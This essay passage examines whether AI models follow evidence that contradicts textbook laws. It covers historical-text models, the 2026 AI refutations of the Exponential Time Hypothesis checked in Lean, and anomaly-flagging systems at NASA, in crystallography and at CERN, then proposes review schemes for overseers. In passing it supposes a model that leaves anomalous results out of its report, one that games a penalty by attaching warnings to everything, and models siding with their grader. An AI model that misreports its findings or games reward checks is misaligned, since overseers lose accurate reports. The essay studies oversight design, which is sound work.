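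*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. Old books contain traces of later times, such as library stamps and modern editors' notes, and the researchers removed as many as they could. Later knowledge can also enter when a model is taught to answer questions, because developers usually train it on answers written by modern people or AI. Luo and colleagues therefore allowed only answers whose words came from old documents, apart from a short list of common words. They report that Talkie correctly identifies the American president of 1936, six years after its cutoff. If information about relativity leaked in a similar way, a model could appear to discover the theory when it was only recalling it.

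The models are also too weak for a failure to mean much, because a model that cannot answer school science questions would not derive general relativity even if nothing in its training discouraged it. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science where guessing scores about 25%, Talkie gets 35.6% and TypewriterLM 27.9%. GPT-1900, which was trained on texts published before 1900, gets 23.9%. A modern model with 4 billion parameters, smaller than Talkie or TypewriterLM, gets 51.6%.

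The developer of GPT-1900 has tried to train it to reason well about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that practised on these observations with rewards. It scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. The task is easier than discovery because someone who knows the later physics has picked out the observations that mattered. A physicist in 1900 had to find them among many anomalies that did not lead to new physics.

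De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a model on a theory now known to be false. A small model first learned English from texts stripped of astronomy, and a copy was then trained further on books from before Copernicus, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Each model completed 1,680 passages, and another model labelled the completions. Mentions of a moving Earth fell from 8.3% to 5.7% after the extra training, and explicit claims that it moves fell from 4.2% to 3.3%. The second difference is small enough to be chance.

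Statements that put the Earth at the centre also fell, from 3.3% to 1.9%, so the old theory did not simply replace the true one. The share of completions with no clear position rose from 41% to 54%. The claims that the Earth moves came from barely coherent text, so they are not discoveries that training could suppress.

De Bernardis also trained a larger modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same old books. It began to explain the sky with spheres and epicycles much more often. But among explanations in the same style, the share that put the Earth at the centre stayed fairly stable. The model seems mainly to have learned when to write like a medieval astronomer. An overseer who trained a model on a stated law might likewise change how often it uses the language of that law without changing what it concludes in another setting.

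### Knowledge, rewards and weak analysis

A model can give the textbook answer despite contrary evidence because it knows that answer too well, because rewards have taught it to give accepted answers, or because it can't analyse the data. Hiding the gene names comes closest to isolating the effect of knowledge. The files and the models stayed the same, and removing the familiar names made the agents follow reversed evidence in nearly every run. The models had probably learned what the names were associated with from their original training texts, although later training could have strengthened those associations.

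Zhang and Li separated weak analysis from reliance on memory by using four invented genetics problems whose answers are in no textbook. Claude Opus 5.5 solved them 42% of the time, Sonnet 5 17% of the time and Haiku 4.5 never. When the researchers reversed the data, the models' answers changed in the expected way about as often as two runs on the same data agreed. The models therefore responded to the evidence but analysed it too imprecisely. More capable models should analyse evidence better, but that will not help if they then set their result aside in favour of what they remember.

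None of these experiments isolated the effect of rewards. The finished Claude and GPT models had gone through both kinds of training, so their behaviour cannot show which kind made them keep the textbook answer. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader than earlier ones did, but they tested promises and instructions, not scientific data. A developer could test the effect of rewards by giving the reversed files to versions of a single model saved before and during reward training. If the later versions followed the data less often, that would directly support Hanson's worry about pressure to conform.

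Rewards can also favour results that overturn a model's own beliefs. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward to guide a search. The program repeatedly prompts GPT-4o to judge whether a hypothesis is true, tests the hypothesis on data and prompts it again. If GPT-4o's average belief in the hypothesis crosses 50%, the program counts the result as a surprise and looks for more hypotheses nearby. About two-thirds of these results also surprised experts. The reward guides only the search and leaves the model unchanged.

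The program tests 500 hypotheses on each data set, so some false ones can pass by chance, and a search for surprising results would tend to select them.

None of these researchers trained a model on a false law and then measured how many discoveries it lost. De Bernardis came closest, but used books instead of a penalty and a small model that had no coherent discoveries to lose. A developer could run this experiment by training one copy of a capable model with a penalty for breaking ordinary physics and another without it, then letting both explore the altered rooms. The records would show whether the penalised copy stopped investigating anomalies or investigated them and left the result out of its report.

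The experiment would need many more runs than anyone has yet done. GPT-6-Astra's rate of 16.7% comes from 7 discoveries in 42 runs, and a fall to 3 could easily be due to chance.

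## AI proofs in 2026 that contradicted what experts expected

An AI agent can reasonably suspect a data file that contradicts the textbook, but it has less reason to doubt a complete mathematical proof, because a program can check every step. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false, after computer scientists had relied on it for 27 years. As Popular AI (2026) put it in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, ETH was a conjecture and not a law. Researchers had still built on it much as engineers build on physics.

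### What the hypothesis ruled out

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. 许 (2026) notes in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that many practical problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography can take this form.

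A puzzle with n switches has 2ⁿ possible settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. The fastest earlier methods skip most of them and need about 1.31ⁿ steps, which is roughly 500 billion for 100 switches. But each further 100 switches multiplies the work by another 500 billion. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that every algorithm has this kind of exponential growth, needing at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles for some number c above zero, which they did not specify. A stronger version, SETH, adds that as rules name more switches, the number of steps the best possible method needs gets close to 2ⁿ.

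The main evidence for the two hypotheses was that nobody had found a better method. An instructor at MIT CSAIL explains in lecture notes that students need to know the existing techniques for solving such puzzles if they are to understand why people believe the hypotheses.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that hundreds if not thousands of results assumed ETH. Most of these results translate 3-SAT into another problem. For example, a 3-SAT puzzle can be translated into the problem of finding a clique, which is a set of points in a network where every two points share a link. The network has three points for each rule, one for each way of satisfying it. Two points are linked if they come from different rules and do not require the same switch to be in opposite positions. Some setting of the switches satisfies all m rules exactly when the network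 contains a clique of m points.

The network has only 3m points, so after a standard step to reduce the number of rules, a fast enough method for finding cliques would also solve 3-SAT quickly. If the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true, no such method exists. Researchers who could not prove directly that a problem was hard could therefore show that it was hard if ETH was true.

### How the models refuted it

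In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a less important factor, it is

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n),

where C is a constant. The algorithm even counts the settings that satisfy the rules. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. This contradicts ETH, and SETH falls with it because SETH implies ETH.

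But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and still 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴.

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a different algorithm with the same form of running time and credits its discovery to an internal research version of Claude. As Majdoddin describes in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the algorithm converts the puzzle into a network of K points, with a string of bits on the link between every pair. Each point has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its links. The algorithm has to multiply the numbers from all the tables for each possible choice of strings and add up the products.

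To do this faster, the algorithm replaces the tests of whether the two ends of a link carry the same string with a sum of positive and negative terms that are quick to calculate. It then merges groups of points and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level squares the number of points, K, the algorithm can handle, which doubles log K, and divides the running time's exponent per bit by √2. The exponent per bit is therefore proportional to 1/√log K, which produces the square root in the running time. Halving the exponent per bit requires raising K to the fourth power.

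### A speed-up that no test run could show

Because the improvement grows so slowly, the new algorithms beat older ones only on enormous puzzles. Majdoddin reports a remark in Anthropic's paper that one of its bounds beats trying every setting only when the logarithm of the number of rules exceeds 8,000. A puzzle that large has at least 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ rules, a number with more than 2,400 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, has only 81.

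Szeider made a similar calculation for the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. On smaller inputs, both versions simply try every setting.

| Algorithm | What happens | Size required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, equal numbers of rules and switches | Beats the best earlier methods | About 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | Beats the best earlier methods | About 2⁴²⁰ rules |
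| Anthropic, 3-SAT in general | Beats the best earlier methods | About 2 to the power 2.2 trillion switches |
| OpenAI, version in an appendix | Stops trying every setting | At least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules |
| OpenAI, main version | Stops trying every setting | At least 2 to the power 10 billion switches |

Better programming would not close this gap. Majdoddin proved that, within the model used for these estimates, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can win on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

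An overseer could test whether the algorithms count correctly on small puzzles, but nobody could test whether they are faster on huge ones, so only a proof could show that the models were right. In a speed test on any real computer, the new algorithms would have been slower than the old ones, and the overseer might have taken this as support for ETH.

### What a machine check settles

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If it accepts the proof, the final statement follows from those axioms and definitions, whoever wrote the proof and however hard it is to read. People still have to check that the proof adds no unwanted axioms and that its final statement means what its authors say it means.

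A bad definition of running time, for example, could change what the theorem means. If a machine can perform any arithmetic or bitwise operation on numbers of any length in a single step, it can solve 3-SAT in relatively few steps. Lean would accept a correct proof of this, but the proof would not refute ETH, because a real computer needs many steps to multiply enormous numbers. Majdoddin's analysis indicates that Anthropic's Lean proof uses a Turing machine, a standard model in which each step does only a small, fixed amount of work.

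*Running-Time Lower Bounds* (2026) distinguishes two versions of ETH. The original is false if, for each value of c, some algorithm has a running time of about 2ᶜⁿ, even if the algorithm differs for each c. The second version is that no single algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so a proof with a separate algorithm for each c might not refute it. OpenAI and Anthropic each found a single algorithm, which refutes both versions.

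OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper does. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with this weaker bound, which still refutes ETH. An overseer who needed the exact running time would also have to check the paper.

In Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), James McCallef objects that AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof and other copies of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared it with the printed version. Copies of one model could share a misreading, which is a good reason for people to examine the final statement and its definitions. But Lean's kernel, not Claude, checked the steps. If the formal statement is right, ETH is false even if the printed argument contains an error.

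A checked proof can also be narrower than the news about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that another OpenAI proof, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, was published with a Lean version but established less than the original announcement had suggested.

### The review by the hypothesis's own authors

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the outside effort to understand, check and release its proof. According to 许, he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed ETH. OpenAI did not pay the three or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, describes a wider plan in which the company hands such results to expert "shepherds".

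Impagliazzo called the first text "completely unreadable", so the team produced a clearer version before the release. In their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the reviewers invited other researchers to take part. They also planned an online meeting by the end of 2026, an in-person meeting in 2027, and a working group to write a proof that people could follow in full.

Most experts didn't wait for these meetings. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites another, an elementary refutation that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published in November. These proofs support the result without relying on the two companies' own texts.

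Other researchers have also accepted AI results before understanding them. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about games played with quantum particles and left the stronger form open. When OpenAI proved the stronger form, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, though he would need time to digest it. An overseer can likewise safely rely on a checked theorem before understanding its proof. Understanding the proof still helps people find out why the old belief failed and which others might fail for the same reason.

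### How much of the old theory survived

Refuting ETH did not make 3-SAT easy in practice or settle whether P equals NP. Fortnow points out that the algorithm does not improve on the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which still take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many switches. He adds that results which assumed ETH or SETH may still be true, although the argument that supported them no longer holds.

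Brunner and colleagues found a replacement in the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older, weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms are far too slow to refute it. When n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, n^0.99 is 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller than n, but the exponent of the new running time, with C set to 1, is only about 7.5 times smaller.

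Many results need only a small change under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis. For some problems on maps, ETH implied that the exponent in the running time must grow at least as fast as √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out n^0.49. Results that depended on SETH are harder to recover. For example, SETH implied that finding two lists with no item in common among n lists takes close to n² steps in some cases, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis is too weak to imply this.

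The Satisfiability Hypothesis is still unproved, and Brunner and colleagues discuss what could replace it if it fails. Majdoddin observed that the refutation also disproves a separate hypothesis about satisfying as many rules as possible when they can't all hold. An overseer who deletes a false assumption from a list of laws should therefore check which of the others depend on it.

### What a penalty on breaking ETH would have done

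Suppose an overseer had trained a mathematical model with a penalty of 1 for any answer that contradicted ETH. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the earlier formula would have reduced the probability of such an answer from 1% to about 1 in 2.2 million. Because of the translations between problems, a fast method for finding cliques would also have counted as a violation, even if the model never mentioned 3-SAT, and so would fast methods for many other problems.

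Such a penalty implies far more confidence than at least one leading expert had. In a 2019 essay, *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, Williams put the chance that ETH was true at 70% and the chance that SETH was true at 25%. Starting from even odds, a penalty of 1 at β = 0.1 corresponds to a belief of about 99.995%. A belief of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which gives a penalty of 0.085. The answer that started at 1% would then have fallen to about 1 in 230, still common enough for an overseer to find. At 25%, the same reasoning would not justify any penalty for SETH.

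These figures also show that researchers can rely on an assumption they do not believe. A result based on SETH is useful even to someone who doubts SETH, because it shows that a faster method for one problem would give a faster method for another. But an overseer who collects these results from textbooks and leaves out the words "assuming SETH" is presenting results that depend on a doubtful conjecture as firm laws.

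Most claimed refutations of ETH were bound to contain mistakes, whether or not ETH was true, so Williams's estimate did not mean that 30% of them would be right. In mathematics, though, an overseer can reject these mistakes without penalising the conclusion, by rewarding only proofs that the Lean kernel accepts and whose final statements people have approved. A correct refutation then gets the same reward as any other theorem.

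Adding this reward while keeping the penalty would work less well. A model may have to fail many times before it finds a proof, and if training penalizes each failed claim, the model could learn to stop trying before it succeeds.

The two refutations show that training had not stopped the models from concluding that ETH is false, although many of the texts they learned from probably assumed ETH. The biology agents, however, often kept to the textbook account when their data contradicted it. This may be because computer scientists call ETH a hypothesis, while biologists state as fact that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells.

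### Other beliefs that failed in 2026

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about dots on a sheet of paper. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that the goal is to place the dots so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one inch apart. Nine dots in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős conjectured that, as the number of dots grows, no arrangement does much better than a suitably scaled grid. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the proof applied sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory to this elementary problem.

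The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, quoted in a reader's comment on Gary Marcus's blog, believed that the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one a month earlier. If she is right, experts went decades without finding a counterexample partly because they had put little effort into looking. Bredt's rule similarly discouraged chemists from looking for exceptions.

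The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that move every point in space using only addition and multiplication. It states that if such a formula changes small volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another formula of the same kind can reverse it. By July, mathematicians had a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Fable. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. An overseer could check it without following a long argument.

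The schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes about n³ steps when each has n rows and columns. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI's AI proved in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof rules out an exponent of 2, which no number of test runs could do. In October, Majdoddin had given one running time on the condition that the exponent was 2. That figure no longer applies, but readers can tell which of his results to discard because he stated the condition.

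AI models have also confirmed many conjectures. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists a batch of results that disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture and two conjectures about networks, and proved Ehrhart's volume conjecture. djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) examined the 300 open problems that mathematicians mention most often. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

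This count does not measure how often AI models contradict expert opinion, because the 9/4 exponent surprised experts without being a counterexample, and a counterexample can confirm what experts already suspected. The count also includes problems AI solved but not the false proofs models produced along the way, so an overseer can't use it to estimate how likely a new violation is to be correct.

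### Why a proof cannot settle an empirical law

These results show that a model can correctly contradict what experts expect, even when the experts have good reasons for their view. They are less useful for judging whether a model is right to break a law of physics or biology, because a proof cannot show that its premises describe real objects.

Suppose a model in 1900 had written two Lean proofs, one deriving Mercury's extra motion from Newton's law and an unseen planet, and the other deriving it from Einstein's equations. Lean could have accepted both, because each calculation follows from its premises. But astronomers needed observations, which Lean could not replace, to show that the unseen planet, Vulcan, does not exist and that Einstein's equations describe gravity better than Newton's.

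A checked proof would still have helped them by ruling out mathematical mistakes, leaving only the premises to test. But a proof's premises can also include false measurements. Even if OPERA's physicists had checked their whole calculation in Lean and found no logical errors, the wrong cable delay would still have given them the wrong neutrino speed.

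## Review systems that flag exceptions instead of forbidding them

Someone has to examine the evidence to decide whether an empirical law is false, because a proof cannot settle the question. Escalation means sending a violation to human experts to judge, instead of accepting or rejecting it automatically. Atmospheric scientists, crystallographers and particle physicists already run systems that flag unusual results, and their experience is a guide to what an overseer of AI models would need.

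### How NASA noticed the ozone hole

In *What did NASA know?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) explains why a familiar story about NASA's ozone data, which he admits to having told repeatedly, is partly wrong. According to the story, a NASA program discarded low ozone readings over Antarctica as errors, and NASA found them only after British scientists published their own measurements in May 1985.

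Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. One hundred units means that all the ozone overhead, brought to standard temperature and pressure, would form a layer one millimetre thick. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back by the atmosphere, and a program calculated the ozone from it. Small errors in measuring the light can cause large errors in the calculated ozone, so the program relied on 21 standard profiles, which describe how much ozone usually lies at each height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the totals in these profiles ran from 200 to 650 units. The program could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them.

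In June 1984 the NASA team processed the readings from September and October 1983, and the program flagged many of those over Antarctica. According to Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They suspected a fault in the ageing satellite but soon ruled that out. They checked the readings against a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal value of about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's figure. The station's value was wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument. In October 1984 new data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's readings, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August.

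By these dates, the flag delayed the discovery by hours or days, the processing queue by about eight months, and the wrong ground measurements by four more. Gavin Schmidt's account differs slightly, with a limit of 180 units and processing that began in August 1984, but he agrees that the ground station slowed the team down.

Poor communication also contributed. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units. His letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments, and no record shows that anyone there contacted the satellite team.

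In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, Joe Farman, who led the British work, said the program was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. He did grant that NASA had kept the flagged readings. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the conference summary supports their claim that the team knew about the low readings before the British paper appeared. The summary doesn't show that anyone noticed within hours.

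Because NASA had kept the measurements, the team could recalculate the ozone with new profiles. It made these by extending the trend between the 250-unit and 200-unit profiles to lower ozone totals. For example, if those profiles had 30 and 20 units in one layer of the atmosphere, a 150-unit profile would have 10. Balloon measurements later showed that the new profiles had the wrong shape, but a map made with corrected profiles has the same basic pattern.

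A hard constraint could have hidden the hole. If the program had replaced every low reading with the nearest permitted value, the map would have shown 200 units over much of Antarctica. Satellites had occasionally recorded values that low there since 1970, so the team would have had less reason to investigate.

### Alerts that authors have to answer

Chemists locate the atoms in a crystal by measuring how it scatters X-rays. Before submitting a structure to a journal of the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), they must run it through checkCIF, a program with more than 500 tests for missing data, inconsistencies and unusual features. *checkCIF validation ALERTS* (Spek, 2020) stresses that an alert is not necessarily an error and may point to something interesting.

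The program grades its alerts. IUCr's *checkCIF Frequently-Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines level A as a potentially serious problem, level B as a potential problem that usually needs correction, level C as an outlier that may need correction, and level G as mostly informational. Authors who cannot resolve a serious alert have to explain it in a response form, and referees assess the explanation. In the FAQ's example, an alert flags an atom whose position seems far more spread out in one direction than in another, and the author replies that the atom is disordered, meaning that it sits in different places in different parts of the crystal.

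The program never recommends accepting or rejecting a structure. Spek leaves that decision to referees and readers, and expects authors to archive their measurements so that others can repeat the analysis. Authors also have to report every assumption they imposed while fitting the structure, so readers can see which distances came from the data and which from the assumptions.

Nobody seems to have measured how often alerts point to real errors. Spek (2009), in *Structure validation in chemical crystallography*, judges that most outliers in the main database of crystal structures are mistakes or unresolved problems, but gives no percentage. For 35,760 structures added in 2006 and early 2007, the program suggested 384 changes of symmetry, or about 1.1%. That figure counts suggestions, and some suggestions are wrong. In one case, the program proposed a more symmetrical structure for a small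 organic molecule, but the original structure was correct because two of the crystal's angles were 0.3° away from the 90° that the proposed symmetry requires.

An alert achieves little if nobody acts on it. In 2007 an IUCr journal published a "novel" compound that was really borax, a well-known mineral. The authors had mistaken oxygen atoms for nitrogen and boron atoms for carbon. One of checkCIF's tests, which compares how much two bonded atoms vibrate, also points to the mistake, but only a reader who recognised borax exposed it. By 2009, according to Spek, automated checking had almost eliminated errors such as missed symmetry from three IUCr journals. Many chemistry journals officially required the same checks but kept publishing such errors, often because no expert had looked at the data.

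### Collisions that nobody can recover

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross inside the CMS detector up to 40 million times a second, which produces far more data than anyone can store. An electronic filter called the level-1 trigger reduces the rate to 100,000 a second. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025) gives its time limit as 3.8 microseconds. A slower filter then cuts the rate to about 9,000 a second, according to *Particle-Based Representation Learning for Anomaly Detection in the CMS High-Level Trigger* (Moallemi, 2026). Physicists therefore keep about one crossing in 4,400 and can never recover the full readings from the others.

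The CMS level-1 trigger combines 141 algorithms, each designed for a particular kind of event. A new particle that produced none of these events would leave no record. To reduce this risk, physicists added two algorithms that select unusual collisions without relying on a theory of what might cause them.

Both are based on autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on randomly chosen collisions learns to rebuild common patterns well, so a large error suggests an unusual collision. CICADA takes as input a grid of 252 energy measurements, and its score depends on the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt grids. The full network, with about 300,000 adjustable numbers, is too large for the trigger's chips, so a network about a thirtieth of its size learns to predict the score directly. The other algorithm,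 AXOL1TL, works on particles and jets (sprays of particles) that the trigger has already identified.

The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two algorithms selected more than four billion collisions in 2024, including almost 740 million that no other level-1 algorithm would have kept. AXOL1TL supplied nearly all of them. The table gives the paper's counts for three AXOL1TL thresholds.

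| AXOL1TL threshold | Collisions selected | Selected by no other algorithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.22 billion | 738 million | 17% |
| Tight | 2.62 billion | 318 million | 12% |
| Very tight | 0.95 billion | 48 million | 5% |

The share falls as the threshold rises because the algorithms favour energetic collisions with many particles, which ordinary triggers usually keep too. An overseer who reviewed only a model's most surprising answers might likewise spend most of their time on errors that other checks would have caught.

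The extra collisions make up less than 1% of the level-1 trigger's output, according to Vami (2026), *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*. They have not yet led to a discovery, and physicists still have to search most of them for signs of new particles. However, two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stand out clearly in AXOL1TL's data even though nobody had described them to the algorithm.

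Vami describes five methods that physicists used to look for unusual jets in collisions from 2016 to 2018. None found an excess above three standard deviations, and particle physicists normally require five for a discovery. To check that such methods could find something real, the physicists tried one of them on the known top quark without labelling any examples. It found the particle, and they could then work out its approximate mass and how it decays. In simulations, all five were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal.

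An anomaly detector flags data that is rare, whereas a check against a stated law flags data that contradicts the law, even if it is common. CMS physicists have to retrain their algorithms as conditions change, and an exception that occurs often enough would become part of the normal data. If NASA had relied on an autoencoder and retrained it every year, the network might have learned to treat low ozone over Antarctica as normal. Neither method can replace the other, so an overseer could use both.

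### What each system keeps and how its rules change

| | Ozone readings | Crystal structures | CMS collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data kept | All readings, including flagged ones | The structure and the measurements behind it | Only the selected collisions |
| Who decides | The satellite's science team | Authors respond, then referees judge | An automatic threshold, then physicists |
| Independent check | Ground stations and balloons | New analysis of the archived measurements | Known particles in the selected data |
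| How the rule changes | New profiles, then recalculation of old readings | Experts add and adjust tests | Retraining and new versions |

The evidence from these systems is stronger for flagging preserving exceptions than for it leading to discoveries. NASA's flags helped its team find the ozone hole, but British scientists published first. CMS has collected hundreds of millions of collisions it would otherwise have lost, but has found no new particle among them.

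NASA could correct its rule later because it had kept the readings, while CMS has to choose well the first time. An AI developer is usually closer to NASA's position, because text takes up far less space than detector readings. The developer can store every answer that breaks a law, along with the data and program that produced it, and review them if the law changes. Answers that training has already suppressed won't be among those stored, so the developer should also keep a copy of the model from before that training.

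A revised rule also needs testing. In 2025 CMS physicists introduced a fifth version of AXOL1TL, which calculates its score differently. Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that the fifth version finds more of most simulated signals than the fourth when both select the same number of collisions. An overseer could compare the old and new wording of a law in the same way, using past answers that include known errors and known exceptions.

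Changing a definition doesn't automatically change the tests that depend on it. In 1992, crystallographers broadened their definition of a crystal, which now covers incommensurate structures. Spek wrote in 2020 that checkCIF still couldn't handle the symmetry of these structures. An overseer therefore needs a list of the tests, answers and trained models that rely on each law, including the penalty weight used for each model.

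### What to ask of a model that disagrees

These cases suggest that when an AI model's answer breaks a stated law, the model should report the conflict, name the law and describe a test that could show the answer to be wrong. It should not act on the answer until reviewers have decided.

A model that helps run a chemical plant might calculate that a reaction releases half as much heat as the accepted formula gives. It would report the disagreement and predict the temperature in a one-litre trial. Until reviewers had run the trial, it would keep the cooling at the level the formula requires. But if it calculated twice as much heat, following the formula would be dangerous. Until the trial is done, the model should therefore take whichever action is safe under both calculations, even if that means stopping the reaction.

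Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, allows such disagreement. Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic is more cautious about actions, and prefers Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic steps that nobody has approved. The passage on calibration does not require a test that could refute Claude's claim, so an overseer would have to add that requirement.

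A written policy does not guarantee that a model will flag exceptions. When the agents that Zhang and Li tested, which included Claude models, gave a textbook answer that the data contradicted, they usually failed to mention the contradiction.

Developers could train a model to report conflicts by penalising only the violations it doesn't report. If each unreported violation receives a penalty of 1 and the drift penalty is β = 0.1, then by the earlier formula, training makes unreported violations about 22,000 times rarer relative to reported ones. A model could exploit this by attaching a warning to everything, so the developer also needs to penalise careless warnings.

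A review system can have the model state a probability p that its answer is right, then subtract (p − r)² from its reward once reviewers have settled the question, where r is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model earns the most reward on average by stating its honest estimate. If 1% of its answers that break a stated law are right, the average penalty is 0.0099 when it always states 1% and 0.25 when it always states 50%. This works only for questions that reviewers eventually settle, and if they wrongly reject true exceptions, training will teach the model to expect those rejections.

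### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing a violation is worthwhile when the chance that it is a discovery, multiplied by the value of a discovery, is greater than the value of the work the review takes. At the 0.9% chance calculated earlier, a discovery has to be worth more than about 110 reviews, or about 110 days of work if each review takes an expert one day. A new medicine or a safer reactor could easily be worth this much, but a slightly more accurate measurement of a minor constant might not be.

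A quick check before review can considerably reduce the work per discovery. The earlier example had 10,089 violations in a million answers, of which 90 were discoveries, so reviewing every violation takes about 112 reviews per discovery. Suppose an automatic check takes a hundredth of the work of a review and passes 90% of discoveries and 5% of errors. It would pass 81 discoveries and about 500 errors. Checking every violation and reviewing only those that pass would take as much work as about 680 reviews, or 8.4 per discovery.

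This procedure misses nine discoveries. Finding them would mean reviewing the 9,508 violations that failed the check, more than 1,000 for each discovery. Few overseers would review that many, but they can store the rejected answers cheaply and apply a better check later.

The simple rule also assumes that reviewers never accept an error. If they wrongly accept 1% of the errors they see, reviewing everything produces about 100 false discoveries and 90 real ones. Running the automatic check first saves reviewers time and also reduces the number of false discoveries. They would accept about five, along with 81 real ones, if their mistakes are unrelated to the check's.

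### Whether reviewers can cope

Reviewers might receive far more violations than they can examine. Crystallography has already had this problem. Spek describes how chemists published about 1,000 small-molecule structures in 1967 and over 35,000 in 2007, while the number of experienced referees fell sharply. An AI model could produce over 35,000 claims in a day.

CMS physicists set thresholds that keep the number of selected collisions within what the system can handle. Overseers could do the same with grades like checkCIF's, reviewing serious conflicts first and storing the rest. They could also group violations by law and subject, because hundreds may have a single cause, such as one wrong constant. Farman complained that nobody at NASA had set up a message giving the share of readings rejected each month. A program could produce a similar count for every law, and overseers could use a sudden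 rise to decide where to look before any expert had read the cases.

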